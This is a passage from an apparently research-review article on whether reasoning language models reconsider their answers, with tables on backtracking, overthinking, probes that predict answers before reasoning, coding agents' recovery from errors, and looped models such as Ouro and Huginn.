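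In correct solutions, the DASH model stated a contradiction and then resolved it 0.92 times on average, compared with 0.47 for GRPO. The researchers counted contradictions by searching for set phrases such as "this is impossible", so some of the difference could come from how the models word their solutions. The SCoRe results point in the same direction, since both methods improved revision by giving a separate reward for changes of answer.

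### Backtracking before the first candidate

Kang and colleagues' count leaves out the reasoning before the first candidate answer, which took up 77% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning tokens on AIME 2025. If the model found a mistake and started again during that reasoning, the correction would show up only as a better first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from the model revising its steps more before it answers.

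Experiments with mazes show that reinforcement learning can increase such backtracking. *BODHI* (2026) placed models at 2,500 dead ends where the only way to reach the goal was to reverse the last move. SmolLM3-3B gave that move a probability of 6.5% after learning from another model's outputs and 16.9% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.7% and 15.4%.

Outside mazes, reinforcement learning may not change the total amount of backtracking. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared 100 attempts at each of 80 physics problems before and after reinforcement learning. The average trace length barely changed (7,148 tokens before, 7,136 after), and the traces contained about as much backtracking, but more of it occurred on problems that the model could solve. This is a correlation, so the extra backtracking may have helped to solve those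 problems or may have accompanied solutions that were already going well. A model trained on worked examples wrote longer traces and backtracked less.

Giving a model an explicit option to turn back does not always help. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) compared models on the same grid puzzles with and without an undo action. Several weaker models used the action heavily and scored 1.1 to 2.7 points higher with it. Two of the strongest models, GPT-OSS 120B and OLMo 3.1 32B, rarely used it and scored 1.8 to 5.8 points lower when it was available.

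Researchers can also insert an error into a trace and see whether the model repairs it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models repaired the error in about 27% of continuations and carried it through to a wrong answer in about 28%. In the remaining 45%, they reached the right answer without repairing the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found large differences between models. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of inserted errors on GSM8K problems and 81.9% on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1 models did so in fewer than 6% of GSM8K cases, but in 55% to 78% they gave the right final answer without correcting the error in the text.

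These differences do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the smaller Qwen3 models learned to reason largely by imitating a larger one. Tsui's experiments also showed that inserted errors are a poor substitute for a model's own. Tests with inserted errors do show that a written trace can omit a correction, since a model may end with the right answer without ever retracting the error in writing.

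### Losing a right answer

Further reasoning can also make a right answer wrong. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define overthinking as continuing to reason after reaching the right answer. They call it "verbose" if the final answer is still right and "harmful" if it is wrong. To find when a right answer first became available, they forced the model to answer before any reasoning and again with the trace cut off after each line. They calculate the harmful rate as a share of all questions.

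| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These rates probably overstate how often models abandon an answer they had worked out. The method forces a guess after every line, and one right guess is enough to count. GPQA questions have four options, so even five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. Guesses within a trace are not independent, but a Qwen3 trace on GPQA had about 125 lines, which gives many chances for a lucky guess. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common in free-form questions (24%) than in multiple-choice ones (11%),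 where lucky guesses are easier. But that comparison pools different image-reasoning benchmarks, and the free-form questions may have been harder.

The researchers tried a simple rule that stopped image-reasoning models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. It did not solve the problem, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The reported harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, which seems inconsistent with its definition, because cutting a trace short cannot add right answers to it.

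Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found much lower rates with a different design. They compared two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The "commitment" is the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now, and the "verdict" is the chance that it will be right if the model continues. Stopping helps only if the commitment is higher, so the verdict alone is not enough to decide whether to stop. For example, if two traces both have a verdict of 50%, but one has a commitment of 75% and the other 25%, stopping helps only in the first.

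In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was made to give an answer every 512 tokens while solving MATH-500 problems. The first checkpoint within 2,048 tokens that gave a correct answer became a starting point, regardless of how the original trace ended. From each of the 379 starting points, the model wrote four new continuations. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the starting points.

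The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. In a larger sample of 2,936 traces, 3.4% had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end. The share was 3.8% on the harder OlympiadBench, so difficulty alone does not explain the gap between the two studies. The number of such traces found also seems to depend on how often researchers force an answer. When Zhou and colleagues halved the interval to 256 tokens, the count in one sample of 240 rose from 5 to 7.

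They also found that a common way of plotting accuracy can make models appear to overthink. Suppose three of four unfinished traces have the right answer. If two of the right ones finish, accuracy among those still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, this selection effect lowered the accuracy curve for the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 16.8 points, while the answers in traces that were still running improved by 8.5 points. In all six models tested, selection accounted for every decline in this range.

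In another test, the researchers picked 90 points where the model had the right answer and inserted a sentence claiming that it was wrong and giving a different number. When the model had to answer immediately afterwards, it was right 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The model nearly always undid the false correction by writing further, but it could still draw on the reasoning in the trace that had led to the right answer. All these experiments used mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

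### Agents that receive error reports

Outside researchers can count a model's candidate answers only where they can read its full reasoning trace. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* notes that providers of proprietary models may summarise or hide the reasoning. For stronger models, much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, whose revisions appear in the code. These agents also receive test results and error messages, so they do not have to detect every mistake themselves.

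Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 programming tasks that grow in stages. When an agent failed a stage, it received a report describing the failure and had up to two attempts to repair it. Only 15.4% of the failed stages then passed every check. Agents also broke working code, so 11.4% of the requirements that had passed one check failed a later one.

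This recovery rate is low partly because a stage passes only if everything requested so far works. But even when requirements are counted individually, the agents fixed only 20.0% of those that had failed. The agents could also test their own code before they received the report, so the remaining errors were probably the difficult ones.

Across all models, the share of completed tasks rose from 51.6% without failure reports to 64.1% when reports were available. These were separate runs, so chance accounts for some of the individual changes. In 57 of the 119 cases where a model failed without reports and succeeded when they were available, the successful run had not received one. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks but gained little from reports, going from 68.9% to 72.1%. If it does use recurrent depth, its score reflects more than written reasoning.

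*LH-Bench* (2026) reports a much higher recovery rate. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 70.3% of 590 errors while turning design files into working web pages. However, 71% of these errors were failed tool calls, such as timeouts or missing files, which an agent can often fix by trying again or correcting a path. Recovery exceeded 85% when a compiler or similar tool identified the fault, but was only 17% for ambiguous configuration problems.

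Knowing that something is wrong is therefore often not enough to fix it. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), successful and failed runs of command-line coding agents received visible error signals at similar rates but differed in whether the agent recovered. Repeated attempts to fix the wrong cause made up 39% of the wasted work. Feng and colleagues found a related problem in 198 of their 263 failed runs, where the agent either never tested the feature as a user would reach it or tested a substitute, such as an internal function that worked while the live page still failed.

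## Is the answer settled before the written reasoning begins?

The counts in the previous section showed that models rarely change an answer after writing down a first candidate. This may be because the model settles on its answer before it writes anything and the text only justifies that choice, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. If it were common, models would seldom reconsider their answers while writing, and the text would reveal little about how they reached them.

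Two papers from 2023 shaped how researchers test this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts and found that models wrote plausible explanations that left out the cue behind their answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. Answers depended on the written reasoning more for some tasks and model sizes than for others, and larger models sometimes gave the same answer even when their reasoning was altered.

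Later researchers mostly use probes and forced early answers, both introduced earlier, or edit the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it.

### Predicting the answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. They tested five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Every question had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. To build a probe, they averaged the hidden states for training questions the model ended up answering "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe scores a new question by how closely its hidden state points in that direction.

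The table gives the results for the two largest models. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct → reasoned accuracy | AUC | Gemma 2 9B, direct → reasoned accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 87.0% → 86.4% | 0.998 | 89.8% → 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 75.2% → 87.0% | 1.000 | 87.4% → 87.8% | 0.999 |
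| Sports | 79.6% → 87.0% | 0.961 | 77.8% → 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% → 88.6% | 0.778 | 65.4% → 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. Reasoning may also help where a probe predicts the answer well. Qwen's accuracy on anachronisms rose by 11.8 points with reasoning, so its direct and reasoned answers must have differed on at least about 12% of the questions, yet the probe predicted the reasoned answers almost perfectly. The comparison is inexact because the two conditions used different prompts, but it suggests that the hidden states held information that the model did not use when it answered directly, and that writing may have helped the model use it.

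Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than random changes of the same size did. In one case, the model began to claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which supported its new answer. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion did not follow from it. But the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from that last step. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe had some success, but adding its direction rarely changed the answer.

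### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues, discussed earlier, compared a probe with a text reader on much larger reasoning models. They measured the difference between the two methods' gains in accuracy along a trace. A large difference means that the probe could predict the answer before the text reader could. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

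On the same MMLU questions, probes could predict the answers of larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family earlier in the trace than those of smaller ones. The probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. A small model may need to work through several steps to answer a question that a large one can answer from memory.

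In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. In these traces, 2.0% of steps expressed a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a decision to backtrack, compared with 4.5% in the rest. DeepSeek-R1 tended to express reconsideration on MMLU after the probe's prediction had shifted, while GPT-OSS tended to express it before the shift.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that a model can hardly solve without intermediate steps, such as deciding whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. On that task, the probe's accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On simpler tasks, the probe found some signal early on, but the researchers describe it as a rough impression and not a worked-out plan. They also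 used signals from the hidden states to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning, which it could do on up to 16.2% of questions with almost no loss of accuracy.

Some probes applied early in the reasoning predict whether the answer will be right, without predicting the answer itself. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), such a probe reached an AUC of about 0.8 after eight tokens of reasoning and did somewhat worse on the hardest questions. It could succeed by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, even if the model had not yet chosen an answer.

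### The answer or the next word?

A model that considers several options in its written reasoning writes their names. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state has to contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that seems to detect the final answer may therefore be detecting only the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several named candidates. They trained separate probes to predict the next candidate the reasoning would name and the final answer. At the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. The final-answer probe was still at chance (18.2%) sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, and reached 85.7% one token before.

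A different experiment gave the opposite result. Qwen3-8B reasoned through MMLU questions, and the probes pooled all of the text so far, as in Boppana and colleagues' study. At points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points and the next-option probe beat its own by 23.0. The final-answer probe was already 40.2 points above its baseline before the text had mentioned any option. This probe tracked the model's answer rather than the correct one. When the model was wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

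The early signal on MMLU is therefore more than a preview of the next word. The task, model, probe and positions all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues cannot say which of them reversed the result. (A later section applies probes to a looped model and compares it with Qwen3.)

They also changed the hidden states in the artificial puzzles, replacing the state just before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. This exploratory test suggests that a model can mention an option without moving closer to choosing it.

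### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer. Confidence tended to jump at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. After the boundary, the forced answer stayed stable, even when the model kept questioning and rechecking its work.

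Before the boundary, many traces contained confident guesses that the model later dropped. Traces with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, versus 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to make the same temporary guesses.

Scalena and colleagues found the boundary after 13–23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' results. However, Scalena's team dropped every trace in which the model gave the right answer without reasoning. This removed many of the easy questions where an early answer is most likely, which could hide much of the effect of difficulty.

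### Editing the reasoning

An answer that a probe can predict may still depend on the text that follows. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models could usually do without the reasoning. But when the replacement was reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task, even though every probe on that task had an AUC of at least 0.988.

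Scalena and colleagues made smaller edits, shifting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by up to five. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the commitment boundary and forced an answer there, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary. When they changed half of the numbers, 27% of the answers stayed the same for edits before the boundary and 72% for edits after it.

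This comparison probably understates the role of the later text. When the edits came after the boundary, the model could still use a complete and correct derivation earlier in the trace, but edits before the boundary left no clean copy. Even so, making half of the later numbers wrong changed 28% of answers.

The hidden states behind the text also contain some of what the model uses to reach its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single hidden states from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model answered directly. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were enough to recover the answer. These states seem to have supplied something missing from the direct run.

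### When the first guess conflicts with the reasoning

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model's immediate guess and its reasoning disagree. To get the guess, they replaced the model's reasoning with a sentence such as "Let me answer him without thinking more", ended the reasoning there and let the model answer. They collected 64 guesses per question, using several wordings of that sentence, and compared them with the answer the model gave after reasoning normally. They measured disagreement as the average distance between the guesses and the reasoned answer for numerical questions, and as the share of guesses that differed from the reasoned answer for multiple-choice questions.

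The guesses were often wrong. On questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 55.8% of the time, and its reasoned answer 99.2%. On AIME 2024, the figures were 3.3% and 76.7%. The guess still seemed to affect the reasoning. Across three models and three tasks, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions with the greater conflict.

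Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning. Dang and colleagues reply that the models took about equally long to reach a first written answer whether the conflict was large or small, and that the extra text came afterwards. This supports their case, but their measure of conflict is also flawed. On AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, a wrong guess can miss a large answer by much more than a small one, so problems with large answers are more likely to count as high-conflict.

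They therefore ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached a first answer in its reasoning. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 54% shorter, with little loss of accuracy on letter counting and some gains on harder tasks. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, or three more problems out of 30. The researchers argue that looking back at the question leads the model back to its first guess. But deleting the question also removes what the model needs to check its answer, and that alone could shorten the reasoning.

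In the other experiment, the researchers changed the guess more directly by training the model on statements about letter counts in particular words, then asked it about the same words.

| Training statements | Average reasoning length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, about other words | 355.5 tokens | 89.5% |
| Wrong, about the tested words | 454.9 tokens | 83.4% |
| Correct, about other words | 600.8 tokens | 67.0% |
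| Correct, about the tested words | 412.1 tokens | 76.6% |

The wrong statements made the reasoning 28% longer but lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points. The model usually reached the right count despite the false information, at the cost of more text. (The first two rows used words on which the model's guesses had agreed with its reasoning, and the last two used words on which they had not, so the two pairs start from different levels.)

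Traces of the guess also remained in the hidden states. A probe on the question's tokens identified the most common guess 85% of the time. When the model was about to write a word such as "wait", a probe still identified it more than 72% of the time. So a guess can remain detectable for a long time without becoming the final answer.

### Cases where the answer changed

An average over all questions can hide the cases where reasoning changes the answer. Suppose a model first answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and reasoning then corrects 50 of the 100 errors and changes no other answers. A probe that always returns the first answer will match the final answer on 95% of the questions but miss all 50 corrections.

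Boppana and colleagues could stop DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once their probe was 95% confident, saving 68% of the tokens while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. The lost 3% may include many of the questions on which further reasoning would have corrected the answer.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers models gave when forced to respond before any reasoning with their final answers. Instruction-tuned models changed 25% of their answers on average and full reasoning models 24%, but the reasoning models' changes more often corrected an error. Models that had learned to reason from another model's outputs changed 65%, though many of their first answers were little more than guesses. The 32-billion-parameter model in this group scored 19% on CommonSenseQA before reasoning, about chance for five options, and 86% afterwards.

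Results also vary widely between tasks around the 24% average. The table shows the net share of errors fixed, calculated with the earlier formula, for models that were forced to give a first answer before any reasoning. The letter-counting, AIME and KnowLogic figures come from Dang and colleagues, and the others from Lewis-Lim and colleagues. KnowLogic is a set of logic questions that may have several right options.

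| Model and task | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Net share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, letter counting | 55.8% | 99.2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1, KnowLogic | 29.4% | 54.0% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B, law-school analytical reasoning | 32% | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 42% | 63% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B, CommonSenseQA | 85% | 84% | −7% |
| QwQ-32B, CommonSenseQA | 84% | 87% | 19% |

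Most of these shares are far above the one in eight that models fixed after their first written candidate. So on hard questions, the final answer often differs from the immediate one, and most of the improvement happens before the model writes a candidate. Not all of this change counts as reconsideration, because a forced guess may only be unfinished work. A wrong letter count that the model gives repeatedly looks more like a real first answer.

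Dang and colleagues followed 100 letter-counting cases of that kind, in which the most common guess was 2 and both the final and the correct answer were 3. They made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning. On average, the model dropped the guess after one sentence, once it had spelled out the word. In a subset where the guess was especially strong, the probability of the right answer rose gradually over several sentences. Reasoning clearly replaced the guess in these cases, but the researchers had selected only cases where the final answer was correct.

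Scalena and colleagues similarly kept only traces in which the immediate answer was wrong and reasoning raised the probability of the right one by at least 0.5. Neither sample can give a correction rate, because both leave out the wrong answers that reasoning did not correct. They can't give a damage rate either, because every case began with a wrong answer.

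## Does a looped language model change its answer as it loops?

A looped model can revise its prediction for a token before writing it, and researchers can check whether it does by decoding an answer after every loop. They have found that the prediction changes often in some cases and very rarely in others, depending on the model and on which tokens they examined.

### How the loop works

A looped model has up to three parts. Entry layers turn the tokens into initial hidden states, a block of layers processes those states r times, and exit layers prepare the result for the output head. Every pass uses the same weights, so more loops add computation but no parameters.

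In the simpler design, the prompt enters once and each loop works only on what the previous one left:

h(t+1) = f(h(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state after t loops and f is the shared block. In the other design, the block also receives e, the output of the entry layers, at every loop:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), e)

Olszowiec and colleagues call the first a carry loop and the second a re-read loop.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of carry-loop models built at ByteDance and several universities. Ouro has no separate entry or exit layers. Its 1.4-billion-parameter version runs a block of 24 layers four times, so each token passes through 96 layers of computation. The 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 layers and also loops four times. Both were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens.

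Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), uses a re-read loop. It has two entry layers, a shared block of four layers and two exit layers. At 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers.

The two models were also trained to loop differently. Huginn's loop starts from random noise, and the model was trained with a random number of loops, averaging 32. This encourages it to reach the same prediction from any starting point, provided it gets enough loops. Ouro was trained with a fixed number of loops. Zhu and colleagues began with eight, but the training loss kept spiking, so they cut the number to four.

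Noise in the starting state disrupts carry-loop models far more than re-read models. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise four times the size of the state, carry-loop models produced broken text or text unrelated to the prompt, because the noise had erased their only copy of the prompt. Re-read models were largely unaffected even by noise fifty times the size of the state. A re-read loop can therefore return to the question after a bad start, while a carry loop depends on whatever its earlier loops preserved.

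Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and a small component called an exit gate estimates whether to stop there. If the gate gives a stopping probability of λ(t) at loop t, the chance of stopping at exactly that loop is:

p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t−1))

The last loop gets the remaining probability. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at the first three loops, the chances of stopping at loops one to four are about 10%, 27%, 38% and 25%. In use, the model stops at the first loop where the running total of these chances reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it would stop at the third loop, where the total is 75%.

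During the first stage of training, these probabilities also decide how much each loop's errors count:

loss = sum over loops of p(t) × loss(t) − β × H(p)

Here loss(t) measures how badly loop t predicts the next token, H(p) measures how evenly the stopping probabilities are spread, and β sets the weight of H(p). Without the H(p) term, the gate would end up always stopping at the last loop. Later loops predict a little better, so the gate would give them more probability, and they would then get more training and improve further. In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue as long as another loop would noticeably reduce the loss.

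Reinforcement learning on Ouro brought no significant gain. One obstacle was that the fast software for generating practice answers is built for a fixed amount of computation per token.

### Accuracy from loop to loop

The table shows Ouro's accuracy when every token gets the same number of loops. The "Thinking" model is a version that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to write long reasoning before it answers.

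| Model and benchmark | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 39.0% |

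By its fourth loop, Ouro-1.4B had fixed a net 45% of its first-loop errors on MMLU, but only a net 2% of its third-loop errors. Most of the apparent correction happens early, so it may partly reflect the weak first exit described above. Ouro gets worse when run for more than the four loops used for most of its training, and the Thinking model gets much worse. Its long written traces give small errors at each token more chances to add up.

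Huginn's accuracy levels off instead. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the same copy of Huginn on GSM8K and found that its accuracy was 26.7% at 8 loops, 38.2% at 16, 39.1% at 32 and 39.7% at 64. Going from 16 to 64 loops quadrupled the looped computation but raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. From 8 to 64 loops, the model's speed fell from 78.6 to 11.1 tokens per second.

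Extra loops cannot supply facts that a model never learned. Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter whether they used one loop or four. The looped models did better on tasks that required combining facts or operations. A later loop may therefore correct an answer that was wrong because the model had not yet connected two facts it had learned.

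### Ouro's test on question pairs

Zhu and colleagues also looked for changes in Ouro-1.4B's answers to individual items. They gave it 1,000 items from Quora Question Pairs, a dataset where the task is to judge whether two questions have the same intent. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, such as "How do we prepare for Union Public Service Commission?" and "How do I prepare for civil service?"

The researchers trained probes on the hidden states at different layers to predict the model's answer at the end of the second, third and fourth loops. The probes became accurate quickly within each loop but lost some of that accuracy at the start of the next. A probe on the last layer of one loop could not reliably predict the next loop's answer.

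The answers also changed. The second and third loops gave the same answer on 551 of the 1,000 pairs, and the second and fourth on only 361. If every answer was one of the two labels, at least 190 answers changed between the third and fourth loops. After the fourth loop, almost no answers changed from one loop to the next.

However, an agreement of 361 is lower than coin tosses would produce, so the loops probably leaned towards different labels. If the second loop answered "same" for 90% of pairs and the fourth for 30%, they would agree on about 34% even if their answers were otherwise unrelated. Much of the change could come from a general shift towards "different", with little reconsideration of particular pairs. Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy for this test, so the counts give neither a correction rate nor a damage rate.

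For comparison, they probed Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, and could predict its eventual answer with an AUC of 0.99. They conclude that written reasoning hardly affected Qwen's answers, while looping did affect Ouro's. But the Qwen test covers a whole written trace, while the Ouro test covers one pass through 96 layers. After its second loop, Ouro is halfway through that pass, and an ordinary model's middle layers may not predict its final answer either. And as the previous section showed, we can learn little about whether writing helps on harder tasks from a probe that predicts the answer on an easy yes/no task.

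Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that Ouro's sequence of hidden states is a faithful reasoning process. By their definition, altering a faithful process should alter the answer. They say they could not manipulate the hidden reasoning, so they instead measured whether the predictions changed from loop to loop. This is weaker evidence, because a model whose provisional answers changed at random would also pass this test. Each loop computes on the state left by the previous one, so the states do cause the final answer, as do the layers in any transformer. This does not establish that the answer decoded after the second loop affected the answer after the fourth.

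### Eight models, token by token

Olszowiec and colleagues found much less change when they looked at every token in ordinary answers. Besides the four Ouro models and Huginn, they tested LoopUS, a carry-loop model made from Qwen3-1.7B, and Parcae and Rec-OLMo, which use re-read loops. Each model wrote its answer using all its loops. The researchers then recorded each loop's prediction for every token to find the token's decision iteration, the loop from which the prediction stayed the same. The ranges below cover four sets of prompts: competition mathematics (MATH), GSM8K, simple arithmetic, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

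| Model | Loops run | Answer tokens fixed at loop 1 | Loop by which 90% were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 70–85% | 2–5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 61–83% | 2–4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 83–92% | 1–2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 73–90% | 2–3 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 85–90% | 2–3 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 83–93% | 1–2 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 20 | 29–36% | 2 |
| Huginn | 16 | 28–42% | 8–11 |

Averaged over the four sets, six of the models had settled on 76% to 89% of their answer tokens at the first loop. Huginn and LoopUS had each done so for only 33%. LoopUS reached 96% after one more loop, so its first loop was probably just a poor place to read a prediction. Huginn's predictions kept changing for much longer, with 1.4 to 1.7 changes per token.

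A looped model's hidden state can keep moving without changing its prediction. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as large as its first. Huginn's states settled for 98% to 100% of tokens, even though its predictions changed the most. In Ouro-1.4B, states settled for only 10% to 19% of tokens, yet the most likely token changed only about 0.5 times per token on average.

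In the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the most likely token was fixed. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain when such changes would alter the answer. Suppose the leading answer's score is ahead of a rival's by g, and further loops raise the rival's score by u more than the leader's. The leader stays ahead as long as u < g for every rival. Scores can therefore change a lot without changing the answer, because they may all rise together, the leader may pull further ahead, or the gains may go to a rival that is too far behind to catch up.

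Harder problems did not make the models change their predictions more often, except for Huginn on arithmetic. In every model, the average number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of the five MATH levels. On arithmetic, Huginn's average rose from 1.3 for one-digit numbers to 1.7 for three-digit numbers.

### The tokens that decide an answer

The Quora test and the eight-model study looked at different kinds of token. On Quora, a single token gave the whole answer. In a written solution, most tokens are easy to predict from the text before them, such as the rest of a familiar phrase or a number copied from the previous line. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, of which 10 determine the result, and later loops change 5 of those 10 and nothing else. Then 97.5% of all tokens would be fixed at the first loop, even though later loops changed half of the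 tokens that determine the result.

Luo and Yu's results support this explanation. They tested Huginn and Ouro-1.4B on multiple-choice questions answered with a single token, the letter of the chosen option. Averaged over Ouro's first three loops, the leading option matched the fourth loop's choice in 69% of cases on MMLU and 73% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the eight-model study, the same model had already settled about 80% of ordinary answer tokens after one loop. The comparison is rough because Luo and Yu considered only the four option letters, while the eight-model study considered the whole vocabulary.

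Luo and Yu also report which of Huginn's answer changes were corrections. Each row compares the choice at an earlier loop with the final choice at loop 32, on 128 questions.

| Task and earlier loop | Accuracy at that loop | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, loop 1 | 22.7% | 25 | 10 | 31 | 62 |
| MMLU, loop 8 | 29.7% | 18 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
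| MMLU, loop 16 | 35.9% | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| ARC-Challenge, loop 1 | 21.9% | 22 | 23 | 58 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge, loop 8 | 14.1% | 21 | 12 | 44 | 51 |
| ARC-Challenge, loop 16 | 21.9% | 9 | 10 | 10 | 99 |

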